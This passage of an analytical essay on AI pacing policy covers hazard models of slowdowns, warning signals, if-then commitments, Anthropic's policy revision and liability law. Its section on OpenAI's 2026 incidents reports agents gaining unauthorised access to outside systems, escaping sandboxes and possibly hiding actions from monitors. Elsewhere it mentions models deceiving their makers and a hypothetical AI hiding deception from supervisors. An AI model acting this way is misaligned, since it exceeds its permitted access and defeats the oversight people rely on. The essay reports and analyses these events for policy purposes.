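Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates two kinds of danger that a slowdown affects differently. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates with every month. Step hazard comes from developing a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with every gain in capability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the total hazard per month is

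(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If developers take twice as long to make the same improvements, the total step hazard stays the same, but people live with dangerous models for longer. Slowing down therefore reduces the danger only if safety knowledge grows enough in the extra time.

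Gan compares two plans for the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. The full-speed plan takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. In the slower plan, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months, then carries out the same 18 months of development. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the lab can match the original pace with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and use the rest for safety. This plan reduces the risk to 8%. Customers get no service for two and a half years, but over five years they lose only 13% of the total value.

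These percentages depend heavily on judgements that Gan took from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by a forecasting group. They include the judgements that the risk is 75% at full speed and that a system of outside risk assessments would cut it to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to achieve this reduction, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The benefit of delay is therefore partly built into the model.

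The 8% and the 75% also assume different levels of productivity. Gan calculated 75% at the fitted level and 8% at 69% of that level, the lowest at which the slower plan keeps the hazard below a chosen limit of about 5% a month. At the fitted level the slower plan leaves a 2% risk, so this difference in assumptions understates the plan's benefit. The reduction in percentage points also depends on the starting risk. Gan cites another group's forecast of a 25% risk of AI takeover by 2100. If that were the risk at full speed, the proportional cut in hazard that lowers 75% to 8% would lower it to about 2%.

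Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, slowing AI development by holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model.

### Why a late pause cannot repair earlier exposure

For a short pause, Gan measures the value of each month as

mA − w,

where m now stands for the share of later hazard that a month's research removes, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the present model in use. This is the basic condition again, except that the danger builds up during development instead of coming from a single launch.

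A one-month pause at the start reduces the hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. With safety research at its usual share of computing power, a pause that begins after month 15.9 increases the total risk, even though three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. By then the model in use is already dangerous, and the lab has taken many of the risky steps that new knowledge could have made safer.

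Research may become more productive as models improve, which Bostrom and Christiano expect, and early findings may not apply to later models. Gan tested both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves computing power from capability research to safety.

| Assumption about safety research | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
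|---|---|---|---|
| Steady productivity, lasting knowledge | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity triples | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early knowledge loses its value | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Both changes | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if both changes occur, and even then it lowers the risk by 3 points. But every date in the table falls within the last 18 months of development, so Gan's early pause could still be late by Christiano's standards, and the results don't show that developers should have stopped in 2023.

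If a regulator has also promised to keep the monthly hazard below a limit, a pause has to begin before the hazard reaches that limit. At full speed, the hazard passes the limit of about 5% a month after 13.1 months. A pause in month 15 might still lower the total risk, but the hazard would already have been above the limit for almost two months. With both changes from the table, no 12-month pause keeps the hazard below the limit, and even a pause that started immediately would have to last 35.5 months.

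Opponents of pauses often warn about an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that lets AI advance very fast once a pause ends. In Gan's model, this faster progress can reduce the danger because people spend less time with each risky model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. These results assume that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. An overhang would be more dangerous than the model implies if rapid jumps give developers less chance to notice mistakes, as seems likely.

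### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. IFP, a US policy organisation, counts more than 1,300 of them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate halt. If such tools raised the chance of a successful later pause from 15% to 40%, they would be worth a great deal on the figures above.

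AI Futures Project followed in August with four options for the United States:

- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- a limit on existential risk, for example 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

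If three companies each stayed exactly at a risk limit of 1% a month for 18 months, they would together create about a 42% chance of catastrophe. The limit also requires assessors to measure that risk, which nobody has done before. Minimum shares of computing power for safety research are easier to check, although it can be hard to tell safety research from capability research. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at only half its usual speed during the first kind of pause, because no computing power goes to research.

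AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, and could set this up quickly. But the US could slow down alone for only a limited time. The group estimates that the closest rival country is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped. A longer delay, such as the 3-year wait in the first example, would require the rival's agreement.

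Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slower progress could give researchers a year or two to work on alignment, test models and study what happens inside them. According to Gan, Amodei also believes that today's models have made safety research far more productive. Bostrom's formula supports waiting almost two years if launch risk starts at 20% and now halves every six months, but it supports no wait if the risk halves only every ten years.

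Companies could also do more safety research without slowing development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a lab that takes computing power for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. If customers give up 11.5% of their services during the 18 months, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. With the same loss of service, the best rule tested that also slowed capability research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point. But 51% is still much higher than the 15% that remains after a full year's pause in the other model, so this could replace a slowdown only if people can accept the remaining risk.

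### Opponents of a slowdown

Some opponents of slowing AI think the lives it could save matter more than the extra safety. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects the claim that, because the future could contain more than 10²³ people, a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs billions of lives. Anyone who agrees should use a hazard closer to the death rate of living people, which shortens the best wait but doesn't always reduce it to zero.

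AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several other objections. One is that a slowdown is futile because people will die a few years later anyway. This is a weak reason to hurry, because the less likely people think they are to survive the launch, the more valuable the years before it become. Another is that nobody could persuade enough people to cooperate. This is a serious problem for a worldwide ban, but less so for a company that gives up some of its lead. A third is that faster work now makes progress smoother and therefore safer, which Christiano thought was partly true.

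A pause can also do harm in ways the formulas leave out. Bostrom mentions that research may move to less careful countries, that an exemption for national security may push it into the military, and that a temporary halt may become permanent. He thinks a pause by a leading company acting alone carries less of this danger, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts present leads at only a few months, shorter than the 15-month pause in the earlier example. An international agreement could last longer and include every major developer, but its members might cheat, and enforcing it might require intrusive powers.

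Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, oppose heavy regulation for now but want governments to become able to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. IFP similarly wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in the United States, and wants the government to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Neither approach slows AI today, but both are reasonable if a pause when the danger is near is worth several times as much as one now and governments can prepare for it in time.

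OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. Technical experts can't settle how long to wait on their own, because the answer depends on whether people count the interests of the sick, the young or future generations. Legislators would still need evidence about how fast safety research is reducing the risk, and much of that evidence is held by the companies whose pace they would be setting.

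## Waiting for a signal

Legislators who lack this evidence may decide to wait for it. Companies and donors often make similar plans to act once AI shows a particular ability or does visible harm. Such a plan works only if the signal comes early enough to finish the response before the point of no return.

### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between the signal and the point of no return. Response time covers everything people have to do after the signal. If they need 3 months to confirm the signal, 6 to agree on what it means and 18 to pass a law, the response takes 27 months.

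If the lead time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 36 months (an invented range), a 27-month response has a 25% chance of coming in time. Legislators who had debated the law beforehand and needed only 12 months would have a 67% chance. In the earlier example of a warning that may come too late, waiting was better only if the chance of a timely warning exceeded 62.5%, so preparing the law could make waiting the better choice.

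AI also keeps improving while people respond. Suppose the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles every four months. (In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated 4.7 months for hacking tasks.) A law that takes 18 to 24 months would then arrive 4.5 to 6 doublings later, when AI can do tasks 23 to 64 times as long. If AI becomes dangerous once it can do a month of human work, or 160 hours, the signal has to come while AI is still limited to much shorter tasks for the law to arrive in time.

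| Response | Time needed | Doublings in that time | Longest task AI can do when the signal must come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a safeguard that already exists | 1 month | 0.25 | 135 hours |
| Building and testing a new safeguard | 8 months | 2 | 40 hours |
| Passing a law | 18 months | 4.5 | 7 hours |
| Passing a law more slowly | 24 months | 6 | 2.5 hours |

An AI that can do two and a half hours of work would alarm few people. A signal that comes early enough for a slow response will therefore usually be weak evidence of danger. Waiting for stronger evidence requires a faster response.

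### Yudkowsky's argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no signal will persuade everyone in time. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

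Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He gives five reasons not to wait for something similar with AI:

1. A distant danger can still require work today. If astronomers saw aliens who would land in thirty years, people would start planning at once. Anyone who preferred to wait should have a timetable of what to do and when.
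2. Inventions often seem decades away until just before they arrive, even to their inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.
3. The date depends on what the best-informed people know. Everyone else judges by what they know themselves, so they will be even more surprised than Wright and Fermi were.
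4. Researchers judge how hard AGI is by how hard their own work feels. It always feels hard, because companies pay them to do what is barely possible. Yet by 2017 one student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.
5. Most confident forecasts have no model of progress behind them. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. They fell silent, and eventually two of them gave hesitant answers.

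He concludes that people will be able to dispute every sign of AGI until it is running. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned, in part, that machines could play chess without much general intelligence. Sceptics can say something similar about each later success.

He adds a "law of continued failure", which holds that an institution that handles the present evidence very badly will probably handle the next warning badly too. Most people who say "later" this year will say it again next year. He advises anyone who sincerely means to start later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing the best plan they can currently devise, and to publish it.

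The second reason depends on selected cases. The examples of Wright and Fermi show that experts can be badly surprised, but not how often this happens. Not every expert was surprised, since Leo Szilard had foreseen the chain reaction by 1934. Yudkowsky would reply that in 1939 nobody could tell that Szilard was the one to believe.

For the fifth reason he also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. The combined forecast of those asked about occupations gave machines an even chance of being able to do all of them in 121 years, while those asked about every "task" gave 44 years. One reader of the essay suggested, as a simpler explanation than confusion, that the first group may have wanted to date "all occupations" later than any of the individual occupations they had already dated. Either way, a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is a poor basis for deciding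 to wait.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Beyond Fire Alarms*, accepts that fear of embarrassment probably makes groups too calm, but she doubts that fire alarms fix this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do and readily obeyed a person in a vest. She thinks alarms help mainly by alerting people who are asleep or can't see the fire, but also through authority, as when students leave a dormitory because they would get in trouble with the university if they stayed.

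In her view, people normally become concerned gradually. Someone mentions a smell, someone else goes to look, and the group grows more or less worried as they compare what they found. Concern about the ozone layer seems to have developed this way. A few people worried first, the US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. She therefore thinks people should weigh the evidence as it comes and correct for the pressure to look calm. She rejects the idea that they must either act before they are convinced or wait forever.

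Her account fits recent events fairly well. AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* even though no single event had settled the argument about AGI. But concern that grows gradually can still grow too slowly. Grace says the process does not look obviously up to the challenge, and people who worry about AI may have much less time than those who worried about the ozone layer.

She also points out that people build fire alarms. If Yudkowsky is right that no alarm for AI will occur naturally, that is a good reason to build one. Long before any fire, someone decides how much smoke will set off a fire alarm and what everyone must then do. That person can be cautious without looking frightened, because they are writing a rule for other people to follow in an emergency that may never happen. Half seriously, she proposes alarms that would sound in every building once developers reached GPT-7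 and continue until the authorities had checked that it was safe.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger by doing limited harm, or nearly doing it, while people can still respond. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. By contrast, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad would be a fire alarm if people widely agreed that human-level reasoning would soon follow. No such agreement formed about this milestone or any other, including chess, Go and the Turing test, and AI has now passed all of these.

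A warning shot may not prompt action because its cause is unclear. If an AI leaves its test environment, it may have misread its instructions or pursued a goal that nobody gave it. Engineers can close the gap it used and truthfully report that they have fixed the fault, without knowing why the AI left. Limited harm can also reassure people, since they have seen an accident and nothing terrible followed. Even people who take the warning seriously may have no agreed response.

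*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes looking for missed warnings by asking what would have made people in 2020 promise to pause AI development. It suggests they would have listed AI that appears to deceive its makers or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause now. An opponent could reply that people in 2020 chose their triggers badly, as others did with chess. That may be true, but anyone can say it whenever a trigger becomes inconvenient. The reply would be more credible if people wrote down in advance what would show that a trigger was wrong.

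### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop a kind of artificial alarm in 2023 and described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction:

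- **The trigger:** the model can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing such a weapon.
- **The test:** ideally, testers would compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, but that experiment would be far too dangerous. They can use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty instead. Most often they just ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.
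- **The promised action:** the developer releases the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and stores its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it does not release the model or even keep it.

People who disagree about when the danger will come can still agree on such a promise. Someone who expects the capability next year would expect protections to follow soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive would expect the promise to require little more than tests. Transformer described a similar proposal for governments, a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or harm, with policy responses.

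Karnofsky recommends a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. The buffer may have to be large. Suppose the capability doubles every four months, developers test for it every four months, the tests reveal only half of what the model can do, and new protections take eight months to build. Developers then have to set the trigger for acting at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. The gap between tests and the underestimate each cut the trigger by half, and the building time cuts it to a quarter of what remains.

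He does not think these promises suit every risk. They work best against distinct catastrophes that people can prevent. A harm that builds up through many small incidents, such as hospitals' growing dependence on AI, may have no natural trigger.

### How the promises can fail

Tests can miss a capability because a model may do much better with different instructions, extra training or access to tools. Testers therefore have to try hard to get its best performance. Karnofsky expects that nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if it has memorised similar problems and could not solve new ones.

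Developers can also set thresholds too late. If a threshold sits at the dangerous level, they have no time to prepare once a model reaches it, and if they haven't defined the threshold at all, it can't prompt them to act. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it deliberately left the safeguards for much stronger models largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more.

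Competition gives developers a reason to break or revise their promises, because careful developers that stop alone let careless rivals take the lead. Karnofsky suggested escape clauses that let a developer drop its commitments if a rival that has made none is close to building a better model. These clauses avoid giving the lead to the least careful company, but they also make the commitments weakest when competition is most intense.

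A treaty could bind the rivals too. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for nations to make if-then commitments to one another. One objection is that they would race to the edge of danger and hope they could stop there. The buffer is meant to prevent this, but each government would have to accept what it would lose by stopping while the danger still looked doubtful.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

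Anthropic's policy has been in place long enough to show some of these problems. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

One of the triggers in Anthropic's policy worked. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It did so without waiting for proof that the risk was high, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, writes that the policy made its models harder to trick into helping with such weapons than they would have been without it. Many departments had to cooperate, and they did so because the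 goal was public and had the leadership's support.

The next levels were much harder. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer implies that the company will pause on its own. Anthropic (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, explained the change in three ways:

- The evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer showed that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
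- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help to persuade them and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen.
- One company might be unable to provide the protections. The research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals and to report on the risks every three to six months. Outside experts have to review these reports only in certain circumstances.

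Karnofsky, who led the revision, says a rise in danger did not prompt it. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, possibly for years. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models had not crossed a threshold, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. He feared that if Anthropic paused alone, on evidence that convinced few outsiders, people would mostly think it was raising a false alarm.

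This last point is a strong objection to promises that a company both makes and judges. The people who interpret the test suffer if the result is positive, so the larger the promised sacrifice, the more reason they have to find the result unclear. But a company can keep the promise and reduce this problem by letting outsiders interpret the test.

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to keep it. Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed for revision, and that a principled change now does less damage than abandoning the promise at the last moment. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and 8 July. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, as Collingridge advised, but makes it harder for others to rely on a particular trigger.

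### The incidents and OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

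The July incident did not prevent another in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

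One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that its source code had contained a fix since February, months before anyone knew the fault was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time.

On 22 October two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several weaknesses they had found in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

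### Whether waiting worked

There is a good case that it did. The incidents did not end in catastrophe, and they gave OpenAI's engineers specific problems to fix. Nobody could have run the September tests in 2020, when no agents were capable of such escapes. If the length of AI's tasks doubles every four months, it grew by only about 6% during the 11 days, so the response was fast compared with the technology's progress. People dealt with these problems as they appeared, which is what Robin Hanson expected for most problems.

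However, the review that began after the July incident was still going on three months later, long enough for the tasks to grow by about 70%. OpenAI itself decided when to stop training and when the repairs were good enough to start again. Most of the repairs concerned containment, and closing a gap in a network does not explain why a model went through it. As engineers get better at containing models, they may also see fewer signs of what those models would do outside.

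In February Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of an if-then policy. An 11-day pause after an incident is weak evidence against his view. It shows that a company will stop briefly to fix a known fault, but stopping for years because its protections may be inadequate would be a much larger sacrifice.

So the events of 2026 support waiting when a developer can find and repair the fault within weeks and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. They support waiting much less when the response takes years, because none of them showed how much lead time is left. If legislators began work on a law after the July incident and needed 24 months, the law would take effect in July 2028, six doublings later.

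## Rules before harm or remedies after it

Legislators who fear that a safety law will come too late could let companies proceed and make them pay for any harm. Nobody would then have to predict the danger in detail. But liability protects people only if companies can afford to pay and expect victims to sue them.

### Shavell's comparison

The economist Steven Shavell compared safety regulation with liability in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published in 1984. Regulation sets out in advance what precautions people must take, while liability makes them compensate victims afterwards. Under strict liability they pay for any harm they cause, and under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the court requires.

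In theory, liability can lead a company to take the right amount of care without a regulator. Suppose a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total expected cost, x + p(x)h. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that a company that always pays for the harm bears exactly this cost, so it will choose that level of care. The figures below are invented, with amounts in millions of dollars and harm of $50 million.

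| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected cost if the company always pays in full | If it can pay only $10 million | If victims sue one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 4% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

A company that always pays in full for the harm it causes spends $1 million on care, which is the best amount for society. A company that can pay only $10 million, or that will probably escape a lawsuit, spends nothing.

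For Shavell, the choice between rules before harm and remedies after it depends on who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. These factors may apply differently to a hospital AI that injures a patient by recommending the wrong dose than to a model that helps terrorists release an engineered virus that kills a million people.

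A regulator who knows little about a risk may demand the wrong precautions. The firm that sells the hospital software knows its weaknesses better than officials do, and the hospital will probably notice a serious error. Liability uses the knowledge of both the firm and the hospital. In the virus case, developers know more about their models, but governments may know more about terrorists, and nobody has past cases to learn from. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that a jury would be better informed than a regulator because it would know how a particular system had failed. If the first failure is the virus, the jury would get that knowledge too late to prevent the harm.

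The two cases differ most in whether the company can pay. An insurer can cover one injured patient, but a developer with $100 billion could pay only a tenth of $1 trillion in damage. Weil writes in Noema that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

The hospital's records may show which software recommended the dose, so the patient's family can sue, but someone an AI wrongly rejects for a job may never find out. If companies often escape lawsuits, Shavell proposes dividing the damages by the chance that they have to pay, so a company that pays one time in four would owe four times the harm. After the virus, investigators might not be able to tell which model the terrorists had used, and multiplying damages that the company already can't afford would achieve nothing.

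Liability costs nothing to administer until someone is harmed, whereas regulators have to check careful and careless companies alike. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs use up at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. Liability may still be cheaper for rare, small harms. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, though, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with the possible loss from a catastrophe.

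Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control ordinary accident risks, while regulation should directly constrain serious hazards to health or the environment. On this reasoning, courts would mostly handle the hospital error, and regulators would mostly handle the virus. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), found that using both is generally better than using either alone. A rule can require basic precautions from companies that liability would not deter, and liability gives companies a reason to take further precautions that the regulator doesn't know about.

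### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil wants liability to cover catastrophes too. If a company could not pay for a catastrophe, he would make it pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that it took the risk.

He imagines an AI that runs a drug trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of compensation for the harm they suffered.

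Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then pay for the risk as soon as it released the model. If no insurer would cover the model at an affordable price and investors would not put up enough money instead, the developer could not release it.

The independent researcher Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to such damages. They may be unconstitutional in the United States, small accidents that indicate a larger risk may be hard to identify, courts' estimates of that risk would vary widely, and companies might hire better lawyers instead of making their models safer. Weil partly answers the objection about varying estimates by saying that any policy to reduce AI risk needs an estimate of the risk, and that a court makes its estimate later,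 with more information.

Weil's scheme also depends on near misses happening. If only one in ten systems as dangerous as the one in the drug trial causes a smaller accident first, a developer expects to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. Raising the award tenfold would raise the expected payment to $2 billion, but many developers could not pay a $20 billion award. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that the scheme can't deal well with election interference, developers that move abroad, or governments that run AI projects themselves.

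Trout would have the government insure developers and charge them a fee each time they train a large model. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, respondents would be paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The fees would help fund safety research. This plan avoids waiting for a near miss, but the fee would be only as accurate as the survey, and Trout says the method needs more testing.

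Private insurers would face a similar difficulty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that insurers will need some time to learn the probability of a rare risk from a new technology. It also explains that insurance would have to be compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never be made to pay.

Other critics think liability should have a smaller role. Weil wrote his article in reply to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which, by his account, proposed using liability mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrived. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability "actively perverse" in certain respects and wants government or neutral experts to investigate models before they do harm. He is especially concerned because society relies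 on developers to discover the risks.

Liability can discourage companies from recording the risks they find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could later use the document in court. A rule that requires every developer to record and report its risks would reduce this problem. It would also help victims assess developers' safety claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that secrecy makes this difficult or impossible.

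Even Weil's remedy needs early legislation. He thinks courts may develop the doctrine too slowly, and developers will change their behaviour only if they know beforehand what they would have to pay.

### How much evidence a rule needs

The evidence dilemma also applies to early legislation. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policies only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Members of Congress quoted by Casper and colleagues made a similar argument against a Californian AI safety bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. California's governor vetoed the bill.

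Casper and colleagues reply that the standard should depend on the type of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use, while process regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them register a model or report accidents. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require reporting sooner, because the reports will supply evidence.

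They list 15 such measures, including government AI institutes, registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, an AI institute.

They also doubt that the evidence will be balanced if governments wait for it. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure and neglect the others. A long run without accidents can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. In earlier disputes over tobacco and climate change, companies demanded more evidence as a way to delay regulation. The 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to technology companies.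 This is a good reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only where a policy commits society heavily, and their 2025 *Science* article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, says that policy should itself help produce evidence faster. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a ban.

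The remaining dispute is about how burdensome such rules are. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registration "practically negligible", which seems right for a form that a few large companies fill in but is less obvious for an outside audit. A process rule can also become substantive in practice, for example if a developer must finish a risk assessment before release and no assessor will approve one. Opponents fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, and that this is a proper use of evidence.

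### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer a third approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people will have time to adapt to AI because organisations change slowly, so it will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They are sceptical of policies based on estimates of catastrophic risk. Casper and colleagues quote their earlier claim that putting a probability on the risk from AGI is "not meaningful".

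They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm when it occurs and recover from it. This includes better defences against hacking, stronger public institutions, and reporting of AI failures. They oppose confining powerful models to a few trusted companies, because that concentrates power and a failure at one company could affect everyone.

Resilience makes late action more effective. In the earlier example of a precaution that costs 10, if late action can prevent 90% of the harm instead of 40%, the probability needed to justify acting now rises from 0.14 to 0.5. Governments that invest in resilience can therefore reasonably postpone some restrictions.

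But much of that resilience has to exist before the harm, and it can't repair everything. A hospital that keeps its old procedures can keep working if its AI fails, but even better hospitals would save only some of the people infected by an engineered virus. Slow adoption also gives less protection against criminals, who don't need an organisation to approve their use of a model. Sometimes a restriction makes resilience possible, as with Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos.

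### The record of early and late rules

Past decisions give some idea of how often early warnings prove right. The European Environment Agency collected 14 cases in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) and published a second volume in 2013. In one case, a British factory inspector warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harmful, but Britain did not ban the last type until about a century later.

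Critics objected that the agency had chosen cases where the warning was right. The first volume's editors said they had looked for false alarms and found no suitable case. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation. They judged only four to be false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of maize in the United States, and the swine flu epidemic that American officials expected in 1976.

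Four false alarms in 88 cases is less than 5%, but this isn't the chance that a new warning is false. The danger was real in many of the other cases, but scientists still disagreed about some, and governments had never taken precautions in others. Hansen and Tickner also started from a list of complaints about regulation, not from a sample of all warnings. Nobody lists the useful products that companies never developed because of a rule. People remember the tobacco and climate examples that Casper and colleagues use because the danger was real, so those aren't a representative sample either.

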